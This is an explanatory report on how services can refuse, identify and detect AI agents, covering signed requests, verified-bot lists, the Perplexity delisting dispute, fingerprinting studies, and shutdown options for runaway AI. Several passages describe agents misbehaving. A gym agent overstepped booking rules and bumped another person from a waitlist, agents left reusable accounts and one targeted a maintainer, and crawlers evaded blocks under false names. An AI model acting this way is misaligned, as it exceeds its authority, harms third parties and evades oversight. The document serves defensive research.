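# How websites, online platforms, email providers and banks can refuse AI agents

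## What it means for a service to refuse an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps, such as browsing, sending email or making payments, with limited human direction. Most of what an agent does to the outside world goes through websites, software platforms, email providers and banks that other people run. Any of these services can refuse an agent without the consent of the company that made the agent's model.

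PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes a man who told his AI assistant to book him a gym class. The agent booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow, removed another person from the waitlist and moved him up a place. A gym can prevent this without changing the AI, because the gym owns the booking system.

The service that an agent acts upon or deals with is its counterparty. If that service ends the agent's access, this is counterparty-side revocation. If the company that runs or licenses the model ends it, this is developer-side revocation. (Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use "counterparty" more widely, for other agents and for individual people too.)

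Developer-side revocation works well for a model that runs on the developer's own machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a developer can do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access and discontinue the model. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers over downloaded copies, because it publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with the hardware can run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the time, as an example of a release that its maker could not reverse. Sharing sites can delist a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse,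 but delisting doesn't affect copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model, rents a server and sets up an agent on it. The agent has an email account, an account at a code-hosting site and access to a bank account. Its operator has told it to keep a small software business running, and it now needs to buy a hard drive from a shop's website.

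The model starts the purchase by writing a text instruction to open the shop's page and put the drive in the basket. The instruction has had no effect yet. If the model were hosted, the developer could stop the purchase at this point by cancelling the customer's key. This model runs on a rented server, so only somebody who controls the server can stop it at this point.

Agent software on the same server reads the text and turns it into commands, such as starting a browser, loading an address or clicking a button. The operator can add or remove a check at this point. Chan and colleagues call this check an oversight layer. It consists of a monitor that flags doubtful actions and an interface through which a person or a trusted automated system can reject them.

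The commands then leave as web requests over the hosting company's connection. That company can suspend the server, which stops the model, the software and the connection together. This kind of refusal is unusual because it removes the place where the agent runs, rather than just blocking one thing the agent can do, as a shop would.

The requests reach the shop through a reverse proxy, a server that receives a website's requests first and passes on only those its rules allow. It can let the agent through, drop the request or demand proof that the visitor is human. The shop can set the rules itself or leave them to the company that runs the proxy. One such company, Cloudflare, can change the default for a large number of sites at once.

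Once it is past the proxy, the agent needs an account with the shop, which the shop can refuse or suspend. The email provider may also keep the agent from getting an account, even though it has no dealings with the shop. If the shop sends new customers a confirmation link and the provider has closed the agent's mailbox, the agent won't receive the link.

At the payment stage, the bank can refuse the login or hold the transfer, and the shop can cancel the order until the parcel leaves. After that, they can only try to undo what the agent has done. Chan and colleagues point out that banks can void fraudulent transactions, but that some actions, such as physical harm by a robot under an agent's control, cannot be reversed.

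The model's developer has no part in any of this. If it withdraws the model from its download page or publishes a safer version, the copy on the rented server will keep ordering hard drives. The shop, the mail provider, the code host and the bank can each stop only the activity that passes through them. An agent that one shop turns away can try another, and one without a bank account can still send mail.

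### The levers

The table shows who can do what. An access token is a digital key that lets software act on an account without the password, and the service can cancel it. The speeds are inferred from how each method works, not measured.

| Lever | Who holds it | What they must recognise first | How fast it acts | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw access to the model | The developer, for hosted models only | The customer's account or key | At the next request to the model | The developer restores the key |
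| Suspend the server | The hosting company | Which customer's machine runs the agent | As soon as the machine stops | The host restarts it |
| Block at the reverse proxy | The website, or the proxy company on its behalf | That the visitor is automated, or which visitor it is | At the next request | The site changes its rule |
| Cancel an access token | The platform or the account holder | Which token the agent uses | When the platform next checks the token | The account holder authorises the agent again |
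| Suspend an account | The platform or shop | Which account the agent uses | At the next login or request | The platform reinstates the account |
| Refuse mail | The recipient's email provider | The sending address or server | At the next message | The provider lifts the block |
| Close a mailbox | The agent's own email provider | Which mailbox the agent uses | At the next attempt to use it | The provider reopens it |
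| Decline a login or transfer | The bank | That someone other than the customer is acting, or that the payment looks wrong | Before the money leaves | The customer confirms and tries again |
| Reverse a payment | The bank | Which payment, and what was wrong with it | After the event, once the bank accepts the claim | The customer pays again |

Most of these levers look fast, but the times in the fourth column are counted from when the holder decides to act. Noticing a problem can take much longer. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* looked at a series of incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models under test. Detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days in every incident, and weeks or months in some.

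It also matters how completely an agent's access is cut off. Suppose an agent has scheduled a bank transfer for Friday, and the operator cancels its token on Wednesday. If the bank only stops accepting new instructions, the money still goes out on Friday. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside their users' accounts, says that revocation should cancel the live credentials and stop pending automatic actions, and that users should be able to do this without closing their accounts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent, which ends its active session, from deprovisioning it, which permanently removes its identity and permissions. An agent that a service has only revoked may still be registered there and available for later use.

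Operators can withdraw an agent's authority themselves, but this does not automatically protect them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), at common law someone who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith and has not heard of the withdrawal. If an operator withdraws the agent's authority on Monday and nobody tells the shop, an order the agent places on Tuesday may well still bind the operator.

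### Refusing all agents, unidentified agents or one agent

A ban on all agents is the simplest policy to state, but to apply it, an online shop has to tell agents from people, and probably also from other software it wants to admit, such as the crawlers (programs that fetch many pages to index or store them) that put its products into search results. Chan and colleagues expect this to be hard in practice, partly because agents can write ordinary programs that visit the site for them. One of their proposals, the agent channel, would ease the problem by giving agents a separate entrance, provided that they use it. A service could then shut that entrance, for instance while a malicious prompt is spreading from agent to agent, and leave the human one open.

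A shop that wants some agents as customers might refuse only those that do not identify themselves. It then needs a form of identification it can check, and it must decide whom to trust to vouch for an agent. It still has to detect agents, since one without identification can pose as a person. Chan and colleagues think a service that deals only with agents could require an ID for access. They see more difficulty for a service with mixed traffic, because traditional software has no such IDs and giving them to all of it may be infeasible.

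Refusing one particular agent requires the most information. The underlying model is too broad a target, since thousands of people may run the same open-weight model, nearly all of them harmlessly. The shop also cannot normally see which model is behind a request. Chan and colleagues work with the "agent instance", meaning the model and its software as set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. That is roughly the right target, but the identifiers available to services today match it poorly. Internet addresses change, and several users can share one. A token identifies the agent only at the service that issued it, so the code host and the bank in the example have no shared identifier for the agent they both deal with. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, points out that a system can authenticate a key or an account without establishing whether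 the intended agent sent the instruction, or on whose behalf.

A ban on one agent also fails if the agent can return under a new identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about reputation systems, and it applies equally to block lists. Scientific American reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents with live internet access, some left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. A platform that closes the one account it knows about may therefore miss others.

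A service can sometimes judge an action without establishing who or what took it. In the same tests, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos model targeted the human maintainer of a software project, and the maintainer rejected the code without needing to know what had sent it. A bank does much the same when it holds a transfer that looks unusual.

### Emergencies short of a general shutdown

Suppose the agent in the example starts defrauding people, and its operator is unreachable or complicit. Much of the law and policy on stopping AI relies on the developer or operator to act. *The Law of Stop* (2026) collects legal powers to halt AI, including South Korea's power to order an AI business operator to cease a violation and Vietnam's power to require the suspension or recall of a system. According to PhoneArena's *Your worst AI fears have been confirmed*, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the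 United States would require developers of advanced models to build in ways to throttle, suspend or shut them down. But a developer cannot do that to a copy running on someone else's server.

Measures against infrastructure are at the other extreme. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades measures for containing an out-of-control AI by how much they harm everyone else. Those in the mildest class, such as closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, disrupt at most a single data centre. The next class includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cutting network connections. The last class, reserved for cases where the alternative is even worse, includes turning off power and industrial production, which would likely harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water.

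These measures target what an AI system needs in order to run. An agent can run without a mailbox or a bank account, but it would use them for much of what it could do to other people, and closing them disrupts very little for anyone else. These are reasons to have refusal ready as an intermediate option. It leaves the model running, but it limits damage and gives people more time to find the server.

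It may not be possible to find the server running a runaway AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres, but are unsure it is feasible once copies have spread across personal computers. Citing Chan and colleagues, they include among their emergency measures strict checks on who customers are, or whether they are human, at cloud providers, online financial services and work platforms such as Upwork, which a runaway AI might use to spread and gather resources. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that strong AI systems run across many machines and cannot be shut down at a single point, so companies are experimenting with layers of defence, including ways to cut off the resources that rogue agents need.

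### What Chan and colleagues propose

Chan and colleagues argue that AI agents need shared systems outside them, much as road safety relies on traffic lights and roundabouts as well as on driving lessons. Most research on safe agents tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions, which they argue will not be enough. Attribution and certification are the parts of these shared systems relevant to a service deciding whom to refuse.

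Attribution starts with what the paper calls identity binding. Someone checks the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions, as a number plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The shop doesn't need to learn the name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper acknowledges that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and it does not call for binding everywhere. An agent ID would then give each instance a unique identifier, which could be linked to its certificates and any bound identity. The ID could also tie sub-agents to the agent that created them, which matters if an agent splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces.

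A certificate is a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can reach, how it treats confidential information, or how much it may do without human approval. The closest existing equivalent is the certificate a browser uses to check who owns a website. Certification needs tools for making, verifying and revoking claims, and the paper describes problems with each. Some properties may be impossible to verify. Certifiers can be useless or even misleading. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, often carried out no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Auditing the big developers and cloud companies achieves little if large numbers of people modify and deploy their own agents, as in the example.

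Part of this had been put into practice by July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, finds the most convergence on attribution, increasingly through credentials specific to agents. It describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

Revocation is the part that Chan and colleagues leave most open. Suppose a shop accepts an agent because a certificate states that a human approves every purchase above $50. If the operator later switches off the approval check, the certificate becomes false but looks the same. Someone has to discover the change, someone with the authority to cancel the certificate has to do so, and the shop has to check it again before the next order. The paper lists the conditions for revoking a certificate as a research question, and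 warns that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it operates.

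## How agents identify themselves to websites, and how that recognition is withdrawn

A website can most easily find out which agent is visiting if the agent identifies itself. The agent can do this in several ways, from giving a name that anyone can type to providing a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. More reliable identification makes it easier for a site to refuse one agent without refusing others.

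### Names and addresses

The weakest method is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner names visiting programs and lists the pages each should avoid. A crawler skips those pages only if its operator wants it to comply, and the file can't block one that ignores it. Robots.txt also suits crawlers better than agents. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports Cloudflare's point that the file can set out where a crawler may go but not what an agent may do. A shop could use it to put its checkout page off limits, for example, but not to allow only purchases under $50.

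The names in robots.txt correspond to the user-agent string, the text in which a visiting program names itself to a website. A site can use this string to refuse every request that carries a particular name, which robots.txt cannot do. But the visitor writes the string and can give a false name. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. The visits came from attackers trying out stolen passwords, and a site that admitted the agent by name would have let them in. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits counted that week by the security firm Cequence across five industries. Cequence also found a real agent at a telecom company that signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in baskets while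 presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser, so blocking agents by name would not have stopped it.

Operators can back up the name by publishing the internet addresses their programs use. The site then checks that a visitor with the right name comes from the right address, which is much harder to fake than a line of text. Some sites also run a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name belonging to an address. According to natielimelech-en.pages.dev's *web-bot-auth*, address lists go out of date and the ranges change without notice.

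The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the internet's core technical standards. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, a proposal for a working group on how bots identify themselves to websites, found that IP addresses, user-agent strings and reverse DNS all had deficiencies as identifiers, and that opinion was converging on cryptographic identity instead.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets an automated visitor sign its web requests with a cryptographic key, so that a site can check who sent them. A company that runs shopping agents on its own servers could use it to help shops recognise its agents.

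1. The company generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but cannot make new ones.
2. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a file in a standard format at a predictable address on the web. The revised IETF draft of the protocol specifies both the format and the address.
3. When an agent sends a request, the company's software chooses which parts of it to cover, such as the shop's domain name and an expiry time, and signs them. It attaches the signature, a list of the parts it covers, and a pointer to the key directory.
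4. The shop, or the reverse proxy in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request. The check fails if the sender used a different key or if somebody altered a covered part on the way. If the signature covers the domain name and an expiry time, a thief who copies it can't use it at another shop or next week.
5. The shop decides what to do with the visitor. It can still refuse a request with a perfect signature.

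A valid signature proves that the sender had access to the private key. TinyFish, a vendor in the field, stresses that the method replaces guesswork about identity but doesn't show whether the agent is behaving well. An agent that is emptying its user's account because it picked up a malicious instruction will still sign its requests correctly. The signature also doesn't show which model is running, since a company could replace one model with another and keep the same key.

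The shop can end the recognition by refusing the key, and the company can end it by removing the key from the directory, for instance if the key is stolen. A shop that has stored a copy of the key may keep accepting it until the shop next checks the directory.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page lists the working group as active, with an approved charter. The group's specifications were due by the end of April 2026, but that month *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) was still offering material for discussions of the group's scope. In June, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) set out a new version of the protocol. TinyFish describes this version as an individual draft that the group has not adopted, although it builds on an approved standard for signing web messages.

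Companies have adopted these signatures anyway. Amazon's web firewall, Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel check them, and OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard both based their schemes for agent purchases on Web Bot Auth.

Many agents still don't identify themselves. Maynard's *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site* reports that Meta's Muse and another agent, Instinct, arrive through ordinary browsers or customer sessions with no identity that a site can verify. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, sign their requests when they run in the cloud but not when they run on the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their own computer if a website blocks the cloud browser, so a site that blocks signed requests may then receive unsigned requests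 from the same agent. Arkose Labs found that personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026). Arkose benefits from a low figure because it sells software for controlling agents that don't identify themselves, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact number.

### Verified bots and signed agents

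A shop that can check signatures must still decide which signers to trust, and few shops will investigate every operator themselves. Cloudflare does some of this work for them by checking the stated identities of automated visitors and listing those it has checked as "verified bots". It has published the list since 2022, and people who aren't customers can see it too.

In August 2025 Cloudflare added a second category, signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* distinguishes the two categories by who directs the software. A crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot does one repetitive job for the company that runs it, whereas an agent booking a flight works for an individual user. To qualify as a signed agent, software must use infrastructure or a remote browser that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, comply with Cloudflare's policy, and generally take direction from end users.

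The first agents Cloudflare admitted to its signed-agent category were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose. Browserbase and Anchor Browser supply cloud browsers that other people's agents control, so their signatures cover many agents. Cloudflare's own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, joined the same category. It already signed its requests, and Cloudflare gave them all a bot score of 1, meaning certainly automated, so signing makes an agent easier to refuse as well as to trust.

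Goose is an open-source agent that the payments company Block designed to run on the user's own machine. Douwe Osinga, an engineer at Block, said that Web Bot Auth lets outside sites trust Goose when it acts on a user's behalf. It is less clear how this helps someone who downloads Goose and runs it independently. Block can't put a private key in published code, because anyone could copy it and sign as Goose. An independent user would presumably need their own key, or a cloud browser that signs for them, and would not inherit Block's place on the list.

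Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through by default, but under the rules it introduced in 2026, verification confirms only a bot's identity, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules*. Access now depends on whether Cloudflare classifies the bot as a search, agent or training bot, and on what the site's owner has decided about that class. An agent that identifies itself honestly can therefore be blocked because it is an agent, as happens by default on some pages of new Cloudflare sites.

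Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* says that a verified bot must identify itself honestly and not abuse the trust it has earned. Cloudflare removes verified status from bots that abuse that trust. Its new directory, BotBase, can also list badly behaved bots and agents, which the old directory left out. Site owners can now use robots.txt to state their preferences for how bots use their content. The file can't enforce these preferences, and compliance used to be entirely voluntary, but Cloudflare now reports whether verified bots comply, and those that don't may lose their status.

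### The delisting of Perplexity

The best-known delisting came in August 2025, when Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its verified bots. Customers had complained that Perplexity was still reaching their sites, although they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked its declared crawlers with firewall rules. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accuses the company of repeatedly changing its user-agent string and the networks its requests came from, and of ignoring robots.txt or not fetching it. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of the same post (2025), the undeclared crawler identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. If that is right, neither robots.txt nor checks on a crawler's name and address stopped it.

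Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day from Perplexity across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million made under Perplexity's own name. It responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and adding firewall rules to block the undeclared crawler. At the time, according to Search Engine Journal, verified status granted crawling access to bots that followed rules such as honouring robots.txt. Delisting took that advantage away from the declared requests. The undeclared requests had never relied on the listing, so Cloudflare needed the firewall rules to find and block them.

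Delisting therefore works better as a deterrent than as a barrier. A company with 20 million declared requests a day has a lot to lose by cheating, but delisting doesn't threaten an operator who never applied for a listing.

Perplexity rejected the accusation. In a reply reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev, it said that user-driven agents act only when a user makes a specific request, and fetch only what they need to fulfil it. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed 3 to 6 million daily requests to it, and that these were unrelated traffic from Browserbase, whose cloud browser it used only occasionally.

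The first part of this answer is somewhat persuasive, because fetching a page to answer somebody's question is different from copying a whole site into an index. But it doesn't justify Perplexity using a false name, if it did so, or oblige a site to admit the agent. Some of the sites had specifically blocked Perplexity-User, the name Perplexity uses when it fetches pages for a user.

The second part is a factual dispute that outsiders can't easily settle. Cloudflare had inferred the crawler's identity using machine learning and network signals, and such inferences can be wrong, especially when several companies share a cloud browser. Signatures would have helped only partly. Browserbase joined the first group of signed agents later the same month, but its signature shows only that a request came from Browserbase, not which customer sent it.

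### Agents that act for many people

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, a post of 5 November 2026 by product director Bryan Becker, discusses hosted personal agents, which run on somebody else's computers, such as Muse and OpenAI's dots. It treats agents on the user's own machine separately. A site that deals with a hosted agent sees the agent, or the company operating it, instead of the user.

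Becker gives the example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. One of them uses her to guess passwords at a bank. The bank has no complaint against Ezra herself, but it can see only her, not her clients, so it can stop the guessing only by banning her. The three innocent clients then lose their access too.

Sites used to deal with intermediaries simply by blocking them and asking users to switch them off. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, quotes Cloudflare's claim that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic", but notes that Cloudflare's post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when it might overtake human browsing. The claim is a commercial prediction, since nothing technical prevents a site from refusing every hosted agent it recognises, and large companies are doing so.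 Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports that United Airlines announced a block on unauthorised third-party agents on 11 November, less than a week after Cloudflare's post. Blocking will become expensive only if a large share of customers insist on using agents.

Cloudflare would rather let sites refuse a single user of an agent. Its framework, presented with the identity company Tools for Humanity, has four levels of user identification, which determine how narrowly the bank in the example can act. At the lowest level, "nothing", the bank learns nothing about Ezra's clients, so it has to accept or refuse all of them. At the "session" level, it can tell which requests belong together and end the session in which the guessing happens, but the same client may return in a new one. At the "account" level, a stable identifier links the client's requests across sessions, so the bank can block that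 client permanently. At the "unique" level, the identifier is the same everywhere, like a government ID, so the client should not be able to escape the ban by switching to a different assistant.

The framework also requires operators to act when a site reports an abusive user, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to demand evidence of such controls before it grants verified status, so an operator could be delisted for tolerating bad users as well as for its own bad behaviour. Cloudflare's Account Abuse Protection, in early access, is a first version of the narrower block. It gives a site a scrambled identifier for each account, which the site can use to apply a firewall rule to that account alone.

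This depends heavily on the operator's honesty, at least up to the account level, where the stable identifier may come from the operator itself. An operator who takes part in the abuse can keep giving the site new identifiers. The highest level avoids this by using a third party, but an identifier that never changes also lets services track people across sites. Tools for Humanity has a commercial interest, since its product World ID is one of the identifiers that would qualify.

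Earlier in 2026 Cloudflare had proposed a related scheme called transitive trust. An intermediary would name the original bot operator in a standard part of the web request, and the site would apply its policy to that operator rather than to the intermediary. In the Perplexity dispute, this label could have settled whose requests Browserbase was sending, if Browserbase had filled it in truthfully. Cloudflare acknowledged that the scheme may not suit cases where privacy or anonymous access matters.

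### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

If thousands of sites rely on one list, whoever maintains it has a lot of power over which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes this objection, though it supports signatures themselves. To get onto Cloudflare's list, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and produce enough traffic. Cloudflare removes entries when their traffic drops off and restores them when it picks up. These rules keep the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but they put new and specialised agents at a disadvantage, however well those agents behave. An agent that runs one small software business would probably never produce enough traffic to qualify.

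Cloudflare also has interests on several sides. It sells protection to websites and development tools to agent developers, and its list includes its own cloud browser. Observer reports that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, has presented the company as a broker between AI labs and the sites they crawl. Indicio, which sells a rival form of digital credential, says the keeper of any central list can see every check, charge for each one, and cut agents off by accident if its systems fail. A central list is attractive for revocation because, as Indicio concedes, it gives an airline a single switch to shut off an agent.

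Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* replies that Web Bot Auth lets a bot identify itself to any site it visits, and that publishers decide which bots to allow. This is a good answer as far as the protocol is concerned, because operators publish their own keys, and Amazon and Vercel can check them without asking Cloudflare. The 2026 rules also leave more of the decision to each site than the old default did.

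A shop can keep its own record of trusted keys, but Cloudflare's directory has over 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week. A small shop is very unlikely to assess them all, so it will rely on Cloudflare's judgement. An agent that Cloudflare has delisted will find it hard to appeal to each shop separately.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes reducing the dependence with a system that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit its rate, without tying any request to a particular sender. This would protect privacy better than a universal agent ID, but it would presumably also make it harder for a site to refuse one particular agent.

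### Blocking listed agents or admitting only listed ones

A site can use a list as a blocklist, which refuses only the agents on it, or as an allowlist, which admits only the agents on it. The choice matters most for unknown agents. A blocklist admits them, including banned agents that have returned under new identities. With an allowlist, a new key gives no access until somebody approves it, so removing an agent from the list is enough to keep it out.

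Loosemore (2026) puts the stricter rule as "No signature, no entry" in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses. Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank similarly advises governments that services should accept only verifiable agents and keep a register of trusted ones (*Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Biometric Update).

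The stricter rule shuts out harmless newcomers. It may also give operators a reason to stop signing their agents' requests, if sites turn away most of the agents that sign. Becker argued for giving well-behaved agents more access because users who find them too restricted will switch to an agent that ignores the rules. Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse suggests that sites can also press operators to identify their agents. According to Maynard, Amazon cut Muse off on 20 September 2026 and complained, among other things, that the agent did not identify itself.

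A shop can't demand a signature from every visitor, because its human customers don't have one. The agent on the rented server can therefore call itself Chrome and return posing as a person. Loosemore accepts that some agents will be indistinguishable from the customer. For consequential actions, he recommends controls that work whoever is clicking, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result. To keep such an agent out, the shop would have to recognise it without its cooperation.

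## How websites detect agents that do not identify themselves

An agent that identifies itself as the Chrome browser still has to connect to an online shop, load its pages and fill in the order form, and each step gives the shop some evidence about what is visiting. Fingerprinting means using this evidence to recognise software, either by the technical traits of its connection and browser or by how it types, scrolls and clicks. A fingerprint can show that a visit resembles earlier visits by a known kind of agent, but not who runs the agent or what they want.

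### The evidence in the order it arrives

A site first learns the internet address a request comes from. Some addresses belong to data centres, from which very few people browse, and some have a record of abuse. An agent on a rented server would look suspicious, but so would a person whose employer routes their traffic through a data centre. An agent on somebody's own laptop has the same address as its user. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent agents to their own test websites. Hosting companies owned 88% of the addresses used by ChatGPT Agent, but only 1% or 2% of those used by the cloud versions of two other agents, Skyvern and Browser Use.

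Before a browser and a site exchange encrypted messages, the browser sends an opening message listing the encryption methods it supports. The list differs between programs, so a site can turn it into a short code and compare it with the codes of known software. This exposes a simple program that claims to be Chrome but opens the connection in a way Chrome never does. The check is much less useful against an agent that controls a real copy of Chrome. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, most agents on local computers shared their usual code with an ordinary browser, while ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool produced.

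The request then arrives with headers, short lines of information that include the user-agent string. If the visitor gives a false name there, the other headers may not match it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined the headers of six agents and found that 89% of Browser Use's requests contained combinations that a real browser would not send.

Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read traits of the browser and the machine, such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together these traits form a browser fingerprint. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT Agent always reported the same screen size and 13 processor cores, which makes it easy to identify. Fayolle and colleagues independently found the same values. But these traits mostly describe the machine, so different agents on the same machine can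 look identical. On one Mac, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use all had the same fingerprint.

The same kind of script can record what the visitor does. In tests by Wang and colleagues, students moved the pointer along a continuous path, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked. Some agents filled a whole text field at once. Others typed key by key, with gaps of a few milliseconds, far faster and more evenly than any student. Agents also scrolled in jumps. Kang and colleagues tested six agents on a page with a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and only two clicked it.

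*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) traces these differences to the browser-control software that produces the clicks and keystrokes, rather than to the language model's long pauses while it decides what to do. Many agents use Playwright or very similar software, which helps a site recognise an agent it has never seen before. However, a change to a few widely used tools could make many agents harder to detect.

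A site that is still unsure about a visitor can set a challenge. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA, a task meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Newer versions often score the browser's traits and behaviour in the background instead of showing a puzzle. Another kind, proof-of-work, makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. Fetching millions of pages then takes a lot of computing, but an agent buying one hard drive needs very little, and the calculation does not test whether the visitor is human.

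### Agents that researchers can detect but websites let in

Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded its visitors' browser traits and behaviour. They sent seven agents to it: Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, divided between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell whether each visit came from a person or an agent, and which agent it was.

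They scored the classifier with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier labels 100 visits as Skyvern, 90 of them correctly, and misses 30 other Skyvern visits. Its precision is 90 out of 100 and its recall is 90 out of 120, so its F1 score is about 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The classifier in the study averaged an F1 of about 0.82 from browser traits alone and above 0.99 from behaviour alone.

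Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and tested the seven agents again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Detection probably had little to do with this block, because Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots and identifies itself to websites.

Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defences. They set up nine protected sites, seven with a single kind of defence and two with a combination, and recorded 1,383 usable visits from six AI agents and older scraping and automation tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, passed every defence, including both combinations. So did Claude for Chrome when it ran the model Sonnet 4.5. Robots.txt, filtering by name and proof-of-work stopped none of the agents. A CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo stopped the most agents, but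 ChatGPT Agent also got past it.

The researchers could still tell every one of these agents from a human visitor and from the other agents. Their classifier used the address, the encrypted connection and the browser's traits together, and it categorized 99.3% of visits correctly.

The table shows how much each kind of evidence contributed. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different agents and Fayolle and colleagues counted headers among the browser's traits.

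| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (F1) | Wang and colleagues (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 0.60 | – | – |
| Encrypted connection | 0.45 | 0.74 | – |
| Request headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
| Browser traits | 0.93 | – | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | – | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| All the evidence each study used | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

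Agents leave plenty of evidence, but the products that websites use to detect them use little of it, partly because they were built to detect something else. One of the Cloudflare tools in both studies blocks AI crawlers, largely by using lists of known names and addresses. Another seems to act mainly on traffic from data centres. The Cloudflare tools let through cURL, a very basic downloading program that identifies itself by name, when Fayolle and colleagues ran it from a university address.

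Many detectors were also trained to sort visitors into people and traditional bots, and AI agents fit neither group well. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* reports that three such detectors misclassified between 30.0% and 39.1% of AI agents as human. Adding AI agents as a third category eliminated the gap, which suggests that some of the lag comes from outdated categories and would be fairly easy to fix.

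The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the products. The researchers had labelled examples of the agents they were trying to catch, and no sales were lost when their classifier was wrong. A company that protects millions of sites has to handle every unusual browser that visitors to those sites use. Wang and colleagues also tested only the free tools, so paying customers may get better results.

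### Which agent, and which model?

A site that can detect agents may want to refuse only some of them. For example, it may want to block agents that run on a particular open-weight model after reports that people are using that model for fraud. Could the site recognise the model?

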